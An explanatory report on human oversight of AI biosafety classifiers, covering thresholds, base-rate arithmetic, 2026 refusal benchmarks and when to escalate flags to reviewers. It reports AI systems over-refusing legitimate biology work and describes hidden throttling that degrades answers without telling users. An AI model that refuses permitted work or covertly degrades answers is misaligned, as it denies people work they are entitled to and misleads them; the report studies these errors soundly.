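# Human oversight of automated biosafety decisions: when a classifier should advise, when it should decide, and who answers for its errors

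## What the classifier decides and what people decide

Human oversight of automated biosafety decisions is the work people do to direct, check and correct software that screens for biological risks. AI companies run this software on users' questions to chatbots, DNA synthesis firms run it on orders for genetic material, and research institutions can run it on proposed projects. The main reason to automate is volume. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, needs detection systems that can process trillions of tokens (fragments of text), according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). No staff could read that much, so each organisation has to choose which parts of the decision to leave to people.

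"Biosafety" is a loose name for what this report covers. The WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines biosafety as the containment practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. It defines biosecurity as the protection and control of biological material, equipment, skills and information to prevent their theft, diversion or misuse. A torn glove is a biosafety problem, and a customer ordering a toxin gene under a false name is a biosecurity problem. Software that screens questions and orders mostly serves biosecurity, because it looks for misuse. Institutions often handle both together, though. The WHO calls the combination "biological risk management", and its glossary allows one officer to oversee both programmes.

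### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is an automated system that scores a query, an answer, an order or a project for biological risk. The simplest classifiers match keywords. More complex ones are language models trained to estimate the probability that a text contains harmful material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, includes this type in its brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

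A score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a question that scores 0.6 passes, and one that scores 0.83 produces a flag, meaning an output above the threshold that triggers some action. The classifier's output is binding if the action takes effect without a person's decision, and advisory if the flag goes to a person who then decides.

The classifier can err in two directions. A wrong block (a false positive) stops or degrades a legitimate request, and a wrong clearance (a false negative) lets a dangerous one through. Lowering the blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches more dangerous requests but also stops more legitimate ones. Reducing both errors requires a better classifier or more information than the classifier had.

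Companies do not always count a block as an error when the person blocked would. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope of its rules, and those rules deliberately cover much professional biology. If the classifier blocks a drug developer's legitimate question about molecular design because its rules cover that topic, a false-positive rate based on this definition would not include the block.

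The rules cover so much because much of biology is dual-use: the same knowledge can serve beneficial and harmful ends. Suppose two people ask a chatbot why influenza vaccines need a new formula most years. One develops vaccines and the other hopes to cause an outbreak. They type the same words, so a classifier that works from the words alone gives them the same score. This question does no harm, since any textbook answers it, but the two people may keep asking the same questions as the subject gets more technical. Anthropic gives two examples of the overlap. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work in which scientists isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom.

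A case can remain ambiguous even after a person reviews it. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal on modifying the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Such work can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic could not establish whether the researchers meant well. It closed the accounts anyway, because the users had combined sensitive research with efforts to conceal their activity. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes the company's view that sophisticated actors use dual-use biology for "plausible deniability". The investigators could act without knowing the researchers' intent because they had evidence about conduct as well as text.

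### Three settings

Queries to AI models require the fastest decisions of the three settings. Users expect a reply within seconds, so software nearly always makes the first decision. The developer can see the text and the account's history but often doesn't know who is asking. It can also adjust the answer instead of withholding it. For dual-use requests from the general public, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training models to give high-level explanations while leaving out the detail that a novice would need for misuse. Vetted users may get looser safeguards, an arrangement known as trusted access.

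Orders for synthetic DNA include the customer's name and delivery address, and the supplier has some time before shipping. The US government's first guidance for suppliers, the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), was voluntary. It asked them to screen the customer and the sequence, follow up where necessary, and consult government contacts if needed. By the time its successor appeared in the Federal Register (2023), officials were using the term "sequence of concern" for genetic sequences that may contribute to the harmfulness of a pathogen or toxin. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces the shift from industry custom to executive and legislative action.

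The latest step is a US policy of 5 November 2026 that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language account of reporting in *Science*. The government will phase the policy in over 340 days. It has made the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, responsible for enforcement but has not given it enough money for the job. The policy does not cover privately funded customers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that gap.

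An institutional biosafety committee reviews an institution's research projects involving biological agents. This is the slowest setting and has the most context, since the committee can question the scientist and ask for changes. People already make the decision here, so a classifier's obvious role is to advise, by sorting proposals or pointing to a passage that needs a closer look. The pressure to automate may well grow. According to 王, the biologist Kevin Esvelt expects the new DNA policy to give institutions' biosafety officers a lot of extra work.

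### One query from submission to answer

When a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how snake venom led to a drug for high blood pressure, what happens to her question depends partly on decisions people made long before she typed it.

People start by writing the rules. Anthropic calls its classifier's rules a constitution, and they state which content to allow and which to safeguard. When the company revised the biology rules this year, its staff described benign uses in detail, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. If someone thought to include the history of medicine among the benign uses, the student is likely to get her answer.

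People also set the threshold. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of content that is very likely benign but that the classifier blocks out of caution. Setting the width of that margin means judging how many students to inconvenience to stop one attacker. Test data can inform that judgement, but someone still has to decide how much each kind of error matters.

After the student presses enter, the classifier scores her request, and for a while no person is involved. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so material she never typed can cause a block. If the score stays under the threshold, she gets the model's answer. If not, a less capable model answers (this is called fallback), and she sees a notice of the switch.

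People can next act when they review flags. In OpenAI's version of the sequence, a filter blocks a response that looks unsafe, the block triggers an automated review, and human review follows "when needed". A reviewer therefore sees the student's case only after she has lost her answer, and mainly decides whether to take any action on her account.

A student whose question is blocked might also appeal, if there is someone to appeal to. Anthropic lets blocked users edit the question, try another model or press "Send feedback", and it uses reports of mistaken blocks to narrow the safeguards. Her report may help later students, but sending it is not a formal appeal, which would require a named person to review her question and give her a ruling.

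Finally, people can audit a sample of past decisions against the rules. The sample should include requests that the classifier let through, because users complain about wrong blocks but not about wrong clearances. Anthropic describes something close to an audit in its testing before release, where models grade the responses and human review serves as an additional check. Audits need records of people's decisions, including overrides, as well as the classifier's scores, so that auditors can measure the reviewers' mistakes as well as the classifier's. For AI agents in biology, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* recommends logging safety classifications alongside every human approval, refusal and override.

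"Human oversight" can mean writing rules, setting thresholds, reviewing flags, hearing appeals or auditing samples. Rule-writing settles far more cases than any reviewer could, but only the review of flags routinely has a person decide what to do about a particular case. An appeal does so when a user complains and the organisation has a complaints procedure, and an audit uses old cases to estimate how often the system errs. So a company can truthfully say that its system is under human oversight even if nobody has looked, or ever will look, at the student's question. Anyone who hears the claim should ask which activity it refers to.

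### What a flag can set off

A flag need not lead to a refusal. The possible actions range in severity from silently logging the flag to calling the police.

| Action | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The system records the request and its score, and the user gets the normal result | The records that Homeland Security Newswire recommends |
| Warn | The user learns that the activity may break the rules | Account warnings at Anthropic |
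| Delay | The answer or the shipment waits | A DNA supplier holds an order during follow-up screening |
| Fallback | A less capable model answers | Flagged biology questions on Fable 5 |
| Refuse | The user gets no answer or product | A blocked response at OpenAI |
| Suspend the account | The user loses access | Enforcement against misuse at OpenAI |
| Refer to authorities | The organisation passes the case to government or police | "Egregious cases" at OpenAI |

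The order is only rough. A week's delay to a DNA order can do a laboratory more harm than a chatbot's refusal, and even a fallback can cost the user money. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic bills users for biology requests that its classifier stops before any output. It justifies this on the grounds that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but users whose requests are stopped by mistake still pay.

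Software can take the milder actions alone, partly because they are easy to reverse. Suspension and referral do lasting damage to an innocent person, and they usually rest on a pattern of behaviour that someone needs time to piece together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such investigations, in which a threat intelligence team banned accounts and, where appropriate, shared its findings with authorities and other companies.

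A harsher action is not always safer. The Frontier Model Forum points out that outright refusal may lead malicious users to vary their approach and make their misuse harder to see, so monitoring can complement or even replace refusals. The Forum also lists throttling, in which the system slows or degrades its answers without telling the user. It calls this technique experimental and warns that degraded answers could badly mislead a legitimate user.

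Anthropic's biology fallbacks were already visible, but the company tried hidden safeguards on requests about building advanced AI models. It withdrew them within days of complaints. It also apologized (Fortune, 2026). According to the statement reproduced in Willison (2026), a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand probing by users, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. That is a real advantage, but users cannot report a block they don't know about, so the company loses one of its main ways of finding its mistakes.

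### Classifiers among other safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards against biological misuse by function, into five groups:

- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, for instance by filtering its training data.
- Behavioural alignment trains a model to decline harmful requests.
- Detection and intervention is the home of classifiers, along with the monitoring of accounts over time.
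- Access control governs who may use a model and which of its capabilities they can reach.
- Supporting ecosystem mitigations are defences that other organisations run and AI developers can assist, DNA order screening among them.

The brief also sorts safeguards by whether they apply inside the model, in the system around it, or in society at large. A chatbot's classifier works at the system level, while DNA screening works at the societal level, where it can stop a digital design from becoming physical material. All the Forum's member firms include automated monitoring of inputs and outputs in their safety frameworks, but as of July 2025 the brief still listed identity checks on users as experimental or proposed.

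The argument for using several groups at once is that a dangerous request that passes one imperfect safeguard may fail at another, provided the safeguards do not share the same weakness. This helps catch wrong clearances but does not correct wrong blocks. If the chatbot wrongly turns a scientist away, the DNA supplier's better judgement does not help, and each added safeguard may also block a legitimate request.

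## Measuring how often the classifier is wrong

How much to trust a classifier depends first on three numbers. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous requests that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags. The base rate is the share of all requests that are dangerous, which depends on who uses the service. These three numbers determine the positive predictive value, the share of flagged requests that are dangerous. A reviewer looking at a flagged case needs this value most, but it can't be calculated from the classifier's test results alone because it also depends on the base rate.

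### Why most flags are wrong

Take an invented example. A chatbot receives 10 million biology queries a week, and 10 of them are dangerous. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 dangerous queries. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,990, which comes to about 100,000. So the week produces roughly 100,000 flags, and nine or ten of them are right. With sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is

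PPV = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

and here it gives 9.5 / 100,009, or about 0.0095%.

The flag does carry information. It raises the probability of danger 95-fold, from one in a million to about one in 10,500. But a reviewer who opens a flagged case should still expect to find a student or a scientist. Changing one assumption at a time gives an idea of what would help:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Dangerous queries per week | Flags per week | Probability that a flag is right |
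|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10 | 100,009 | 0.0095% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 100,010 | 0.010% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 10 | 10,009 | 0.095% |
| 95% | 0.0001% | 10 | 19 or 20 | 49% |
| 95% | 1% | 1,000 | 100,940 | 0.94% |

Perfect sensitivity would catch the one dangerous query missed every two weeks, which would save lives if that query mattered, but it would barely change the probability that a flagged query is dangerous. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would make that probability about ten times as high. For a flagged query to have an even chance of being dangerous, the classifier would have to flag only about one legitimate query in a million. The base rate, varied in the last row, is a guess, because nobody knows how many dangerous queries a real service receives. A hundredfold error in that guess changes the answer about a hundredfold. The same arithmetic applies to people who screen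 DNA customers, since they also make both kinds of error.

Accuracy is a poor summary for the same reason. A classifier that never flags anything would be right about 99.9999% of the queries in this example.

If the 1% error rate applied evenly across subjects, a biologist who asked 50 questions a week would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrong flag each week (1 − 0.99^50). In practice errors cluster by subject, so a virologist would be wrongly flagged more often than that, while an ecologist might never see a wrong flag.

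### Tests of whole systems

Several research groups published tests in 2026 that measure both kinds of error. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, put 542 questions to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Sentinel Bio, Coefficient Giving and several unnamed AI firms contributed funding. The team declares no conflict of interest and reports that the funders had no role in the questions or the analysis. Fifteen specialists wrote the questions and sorted them into three risk sets:

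- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 questions about the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse for practically everyone.
- Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) has 149 questions that a model should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers.
- Related Biology has 144 harmless questions, some of them deliberately close to the boundary, which a model should always answer.

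On the first two sets together, the rate of correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share in the test. If we treat each whole system as a classifier, the most sensitive one had a false-positive rate of about 24%.

The 24% rate doesn't predict how often the model would refuse ordinary biology questions. The wrongly refused questions clustered near the boundary of risk, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes them as judgement-call errors. A test set with more high-school genetics and less virology would have produced a lower rate from the same model. The sensitivity figure is also an average across topics. A single theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, accounted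 for 42–45% of the dangerous questions that the four most cautious models answered. A system can therefore refuse 95% of a dangerous test set and still be weak on one whole topic, which may be the one an attacker cares about.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which work through a task in several steps using files and software tools. The 61 "Routine" tasks come from published research. One calls for protein fragments that bind a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom development. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional and conceal a hazard in the attached data. The team ran 16 combinations of model and harness (the software that gives an agent its tools) three times on every task, for 5,136 runs in all. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks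 more often than the dangerous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which can stop a request before the model has reasoned about it.

One way to measure a classifier's accuracy is Youden's J, its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that flags at random scores 0. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares 19 models on matched prompts. It uses J because refusal rate alone can misrank models, since a system can refuse more dangerous requests by refusing more of everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a J of about 0.73 on BioTIER. Most systems in the BioSecBench-Refusal test have a negative J. Systems that refused more Red-Team tasks also tended to refuse more Routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91, and Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mostly react to the wording of a request.

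The choice of tasks explains part of this. The Routine tasks are full of words that a filter might react to, and the Red-Team tasks avoid the obvious ones, so the negative J is little evidence of how the filter handles openly dangerous requests. The 74% is also not strictly an error rate, because Wintermute and colleagues say that their Routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that no single refusal profile is correct. They also have a commercial interest. Half of the 16 authors list an affiliation with one of two companies, American Wetware or LatchBio, and the team presents the benchmark as an aid to deploying agents for biotechnology research. LatchBio ran the tests on its own platform and lists the paper among its biosecurity research in *Latch Biosecurity*. Companies in this position presumably want fewer wrong blocks. This is no reason to dismiss the numbers, but it makes an independent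 replication more valuable.

GPT-5.5 refused no more than about 2% of the harmless questions in BioTIER but about 44% of the Routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, 40% through the provider's filter and 4% through the model's own decision. Both results can be right because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. A harmless BioTIER question is usually short and conceptual, whereas a Routine task is laboratory work with data attached, and a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail. A false-positive rate measured on textbook questions is therefore a poor guide to how often a biotechnology firm's scientists will be wrongly blocked.

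### Finding the component that errs

When a commercial chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the refusal came from a classifier, the model's training or some other filter. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* therefore tested six open classifiers by themselves. It took 33 Red-Team and 40 Routine tasks from LatchBio's benchmark, pasted the data files into the text, ran each classifier three times and used the majority vote.

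Llama Guard 4 did best. It flagged 76% of the dangerous tasks but also 22 of the 40 legitimate ones (55%), which gives a J of about 0.2. Nemotron accepted 88% of the legitimate tasks but caught only 9% of the dangerous ones. Shieldstral, a new classifier from the French company Mistral, outputs a continuous score, so its user can choose the threshold. No threshold worked well here because it tended to score the legitimate tasks higher. A randomly chosen dangerous task scored higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one only 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

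Llama Guard 4 also often flagged cases under the wrong category. Its category for indiscriminate weapons, which covers biological ones, fired 34 times on legitimate research and 3 times on actual threats. It flagged many of the real threats under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files. A reviewer who sees the wrong category next to a case may find it easy to dismiss a correct flag.

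LatchBio concedes that some of these classifiers were not trained for the task it tested, and only Llama Guard 4's categories explicitly mention biological weapons. The test also included only 33 dangerous tasks, so the 95% confidence interval around the 76% runs from about 58% to 89%. Still, the test shows that a general-purpose safety classifier needs its own biology test before anyone relies on it in biology.

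A classifier trained for one narrow job can do far better. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and other academic institutes in China, introduced SPIKE-Bench, a set of 631 requests to design toxin proteins, and a classifier, BioSafe-Guard. The classifier flagged 624 of those requests and 3 of 300 benign protein-design requests. This is a favourable test, since the training and test requests came from the same database, though the two sets do not overlap.

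The seven proteins the classifier missed included an antimicrobial peptide, an insulin-like peptide and an enzyme that dissolves blood clots. UniProtKB, a public protein database, lists all seven as toxins, but researchers also study them for medicine, agriculture or basic biochemistry. The three false alarms were a tick saliva protein used in anticoagulant research, an antimicrobial protein made by a bacterium, and a bacterial protein used to study inflammation. Quan and colleagues conclude that a single prompt does not always reveal whether its purpose is harmful, and that any classifier working from text alone will have the same limitation.

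If a person reviews only the uncertain cases, they will not see the classifier's confident errors. The classifier's threshold was 0.5. Two of the seven missed requests scored 0.41 and 0.19, and the other five scored below 0.02. A rule that sent everything between 0.1 and 0.9 to a reviewer would have caught only the first two.

SPIKE-Bench also shows how much the mix of requests in a test can raise a classifier's precision, another name for positive predictive value. Quan and colleagues report a precision of 99.5%, which is that high because two thirds of their test requests were dangerous. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, about 0.01% of flags would be correct in the invented chatbot above.

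Many products add their own safeguard to another company's model, which makes wrong blocks harder to trace. The model's provider may refuse a request, and if it doesn't, the product's own controller can still add a warning, remove part of the answer or refuse. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) of New York University measured how often such a system interferes with legitimate requests.

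The main test used 104 pairs of biology questions, each with a benign version and an adversarially framed one. Both configurations ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The one with a simple text-pattern controller interfered with 31 of the 104 benign questions (29.8%), and the one with a Gemini model as moderator interfered with 42 (40.4%). Mahato had required in advance that the upper confidence bound on this rate stay below 20%. The bounds were 40.9% and 51.8%, so both configurations failed. They did distinguish between the two versions, interfering with 91.3% and 88.5% of the adversarial questions. A configuration can evidently have a high J and still burden legitimate users more than an organisation has decided to accept.

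Mahato then traced the wrong blocks to the provider. It alone had refused 31 of the benign questions, so the text-pattern controller had added none. If the provider refuses a share *P* of legitimate requests and the controller stops a share *D* of the rest, the total share blocked is *P* + (1 − *P*)*D*, which is never less than *P*. On a separate set of legitimate questions, providers refused 33.1% of those sent to Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none sent to Gemini 3.5 or o4-mini. A company that builds on either Claude model and promises to stop at most 20% of such questions will break its promise wherever it sets its own threshold. To keep it, the company would have to switch models or get the provider to change something.

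### How large a sample a claim needs

A test with no false alarms may establish little about how often a classifier is wrong. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) compared language models as screeners, and some raised no false alarms on 100 benign sequences. The 95% upper bound on such a model's false-positive rate is still 2.95%. The three built BioFirewall, which screens plans for editing genomes, at the Vellore Institute of Technology in India, so they are evaluating their own product, but they are unusually strict about what their numbers can support.

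If the classifier's true rate of wrong flags is *p*, the chance of 100 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. At *p* = 2.95% that chance is 5%, so a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 3 in 100 cases would still pass the test one time in twenty. For larger samples, the error rate that gives this 5% chance is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

Calculating an upper bound on a classifier's error rate this way assumes that the test cases are independent. BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on its rate of wrongful refusals. But Ali and colleagues had generated the plans from three templates, and 280 of them differed only in the name of the gene. Counting three independent cases instead of 288 raises the upper bound to 63.2%. Ali and colleagues report both figures and claim no guarantee for real use. Readers of a vendor's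 claim about "10,000 test cases" should ask how many of those cases are independent.

To support a false-positive rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 2,995 independent legitimate requests without a single false alarm. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 4,750, and two raise it to about 6,300. Even these numbers are optimistic as a plan. A classifier with a true rate of 0.05%, comfortably within the claim, would get through 2,995 requests without a false alarm only about 22% of the time. To estimate a rate near 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points either way takes roughly 15,000 requests. None of the 2026 tests comes close:

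| Test | Legitimate cases | Lowest upper bound it could establish, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LatchBio, standalone classifiers | 40 | 7.2% |
| Wintermute and colleagues, Routine tasks | 61 | 4.8% |
| Ali and colleagues, benign sequences | 100 | 2.95% |
| Mahato, benign questions | 104 | 2.8% |
| Marshall and colleagues, Related Biology | 144 | 2.1% |
| Quan and colleagues, benign protein requests | 300 | 1.0% |

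Marshall and colleagues collected 1,440 answers per model on the Related Biology set, but these were ten answers to each of 144 questions, and repeating questions adds little precision. Small samples also leave wide margins around rates that are not zero. Quan and colleagues found 3 false alarms in 300, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. For the invented chatbot, that range means 20,000 to 290,000 wrong flags a week, and an organisation would staff its review team quite differently at each end.

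Operators of large services have an advantage over outside testers because they can read the share of traffic that the classifier flags from their logs. When danger is very rare, almost every flag is wrong, so this flag rate is nearly the same as the false-positive rate. In the example, the flag rate is 1.0001% and the false-positive rate is 1%. If a company publishes a false-positive rate far below its flag rate, it is probably using a narrower definition of a false positive, as Anthropic does. Buyers and auditors should ask for both numbers.

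Logs are much less useful for measuring sensitivity. Anthropic reports an 85% cut in Fable 5 fallbacks, which means fewer interruptions, but the number of fallbacks doesn't show whether more dangerous requests now get through. Random audits of passed requests don't solve this either. In the example, the classifier misses one dangerous query every two weeks, among about 20 million that pass. An auditor who read 10,000 randomly chosen passed queries every week would find a missed one about once every 38 years.

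Testers therefore have to plant dangerous requests themselves. The sample can be smaller, since catching 59 planted requests without a miss would support a sensitivity above 95%. The result is useful only if the planted requests closely resemble what real attackers would send, and a larger sample does not make them more realistic.

### What a test set leaves out

No published benchmark is a random sample of what users ask. Experts write or select the items, often near the boundary, and Mahato warns that fixed test items do not establish rates for a population. A company can get closer to real use by labelling a sample of its own traffic, with suitable protection for users' privacy. It should also repeat the test, because safeguards can change under the same model name, which makes an error rate hard to use without a date and version. When Marshall and colleagues ran four models again in July,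 weeks after the first run, correct refusals had risen by 28 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, fallen by 15 for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20, and held steady for Claude Opus 4.8. LatchBio re-tested Grok using a later model, 4.6, and found a significant improvement over the versions it had tested earlier.

The text of a dual-use question does not show what the user intends. Refusing a question from the Biomedical DURC set is correct if the user is an anonymous member of the public, but a false positive if the user is a verified virologist. A classifier's measured sensitivity and false-positive rate on such questions therefore depend partly on which user the tester had in mind.

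Experts also disagree about the text itself. Marshall and colleagues included a question only after its reviewers reached consensus, and acknowledge that edge cases may remain. The consensus rule makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the questions on which reasonable experts differ, which a human reviewer is likely to find hardest. Mahato faced a similar choice and used only the 104 of 169 available pairs whose labels called for answering one version and refusing the other.

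Disagreement among experts also limits how low a false-alarm rate anyone can measure. Suppose a tester collects 3,000 supposedly legitimate requests to check a claimed rate of 0.1%, and stricter experts would call 15 of them dangerous. At the claimed rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about three requests. If it flags the 15 disputed ones, it fails the test badly, although half the experts might say it was right. At rates this low, the tester needs several experts to label each request independently and should publish how often they disagreed.

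The hardest gap concerns requests that are dangerous only in combination. BioTIER scores single questions, but Wintermute and colleagues think that harmful use is unlikely to result from a single prompt and would involve many exchanges, with laboratory results in between. Ali and colleagues add that a screen which judges each item separately will miss a harmful plan whose parts each look acceptable. The system can then fail even if every label is correct. Per-query sensitivity is meaningless for a plan spread over twenty queries, because no single query is dangerous.

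An organisation that worries about this has to score conversations, accounts or whole projects, and measure the errors again for that unit. The base rate will be different, since a million queries may come from fifty thousand accounts. A false alarm will also have different consequences, because it puts a person's whole history under suspicion. The sample will be harder to assemble, because supporting the same 0.1% requires thousands of complete, independent, legitimate user histories.

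## Choosing between a binding decision and advice

Before letting a classifier decide, an organisation needs to know the classifier's error rates, how much harm each kind of error does, and whether a person would do better on the same case. A pharmacy system that withholds one legitimate prescription in a hundred could kill people, while a spam filter that hides good emails at the same rate is only a nuisance.

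### What allowing, blocking and reviewing cost

Let *p* be the probability that a request is dangerous, *B* the cost of a wrong block and *M* the cost of a wrong clearance. Allowing the request costs *M* if it is dangerous and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is *pM*. Blocking costs *B* if the request is legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

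Suppose a wrong clearance is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block, so that *B* = 1 and *M* = 10,000. The organisation should then block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. Just above that threshold, nearly 9,999 of every 10,000 blocks will be wrong. That many wrong blocks are worth accepting because a wrong clearance is so much worse, so they don't mean the classifier is malfunctioning.

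Human review is a third option. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing one case, *m* the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer clears by mistake, and *f* the share of legitimate cases that the reviewer blocks by mistake. The expected cost of review is

*r* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

If *r* = 0.2, *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.05, which are invented values like the others, review has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 0.003% and 0.037%. Below that range the organisation should allow the request, and above it the organisation should block the request without review. The flag from the base-rate example had a 0.0095% chance of being right, so it falls within the range. Allowing that request has an expected loss of 0.95, compared with 1.00 for blocking it and 0.44 for reviewing it.

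For other values, two formulas give the ends of the band:

- Review is cheaper than allowing when *p* > (*r* + *fB*) / ((1 − *m*)*M* + *fB*).
- Review is cheaper than blocking when *p* < ((1 − *f*)*B* − *r*) / (*mM* + (1 − *f*)*B*).

Review saves the most where allowing and blocking cost the same, which is at 0.01% here. If an organisation has too few reviewers, it should give them the cases near that point. A queue with the highest scores on top does the opposite. It uses up reviewers on requests that the organisation should simply block, since a reviewer who misses one dangerous case in five will release some of them. (The people behind the highest scores may still deserve an investigation, but that is a separate decision from whether to answer the request.)

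For some values there is no band. When *M* is much larger than *B*, review can be the lowest-cost option only if *r*/*B* + *m* + *f* is less than 1. In the example the sum is 0.45. The quantity 1 − *m* − *f* is the reviewer's Youden's J, so J must exceed *r*/*B*, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong block. If a review costs more than a wrong block, even a perfect reviewer isn't worth using for that decision.

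### Deciding when to hand a case over

In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out the reject option, which lets a classifier withhold a decision, for machines that read printed characters. He analysed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If misreading a character counts as a loss of 1 and rejecting it counts as a loss of 0.2, the machine should reject any character for which its best guess has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Something else, often a person, then deals with the rejected character.

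Chow gave rejection a fixed cost, which in the terms used above is equivalent to assuming a reviewer who never errs (*m* and *f* are both zero). With *r* still at 0.2, the review band would stretch from 0.002% to 80%, and nearly every suspicious request would go to a person. Raising the miss rate to one in five lowers the top of the band to about 0.04%. When a wrong clearance is this harmful, the reviewer's miss rate matters far more than the reviewer's salary in deciding which requests to send for review.

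Later researchers accounted for the person's errors. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed "learning to defer", in which software takes account of the human decision-maker's accuracy and bias when learning which cases to hand over. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train a classifier together with a rule for handing cases over, using samples of the expert's past decisions.

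Chow's rule refers a case to a person when the classifier's confidence is low, whereas learning to defer refers it when the person is likely to decide it better. The two can select different cases. A classifier might be confident that an antivenom project is dangerous because the proposal is full of toxin names, while a toxicologist on the review team would quickly clear it. Chow's rule would not send her the proposal, but a learned rule could if past records showed that she reliably corrects this kind of flag. Conversely, asking a person to judge a long DNA sequence by eye is pointless, however low the classifier's confidence.

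This method is hard to apply in biosafety because training needs cases with a known reviewer decision and a known right answer, and real traffic contains almost no confirmed dangerous requests. The organisation would have to plant them, as it does to measure the classifier's sensitivity. It would also have to repeat the training when the review team changes, because the rule is fitted to particular reviewers' strengths. In a simpler version that needs no machine learning, the organisation records reviewers' error rates by topic and sends each topic to people only if they do better on it than the classifier.

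### Where the calculation is fragile

Nobody knows *M*. The table gives the expected cost of each option for the same flag, at 0.0095%, under three guesses:

| Cost of a wrong clearance (*M*) | Allow | Review | Block | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **0.10** | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.03% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | **0.44** | 1.00 | 0.003% to 0.037% |
| 100,000 | 9.50 | 2.15 | **1.00** | 0.0003% to 0.0037% |

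Raising *M* tenfold moves the whole band down tenfold, which changes the right response to the flag from review to a block. Each option is best in one row, so someone free to choose *M* can justify any of them. Review is the right answer when *M* is between about 3,300 and 39,500, a twelvefold range that is narrow for a number people can only guess at.

The loss from blocking is 1.00 in every row, whereas the loss from a wrong clearance may have no limit. This is the best argument for a binding output when the possible harm is catastrophic. In the base-rate example, about one in 20 million of the requests that the classifier passes is dangerous. But if *M* is more than about 20 million times *B*, the same argument implies that the organisation should block those requests too, which would close the service and leave no use for a classifier.

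*M* is the extra harm to expect from this particular answer. It is smaller than the harm of a pandemic, because most people who ask a dangerous question would fail at some later step or could find the answer elsewhere. *M* therefore depends on which model answers. A question that was safe enough to leave to last year's model may need a lower threshold on this year's, even if the same person asks it in the same words.

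The three costs also fall on different people. Users bear *B* and strangers bear most of *M*. Only *r* is sure to appear in the organisation's budget, so an organisation that counts only its own expenses will review too little.

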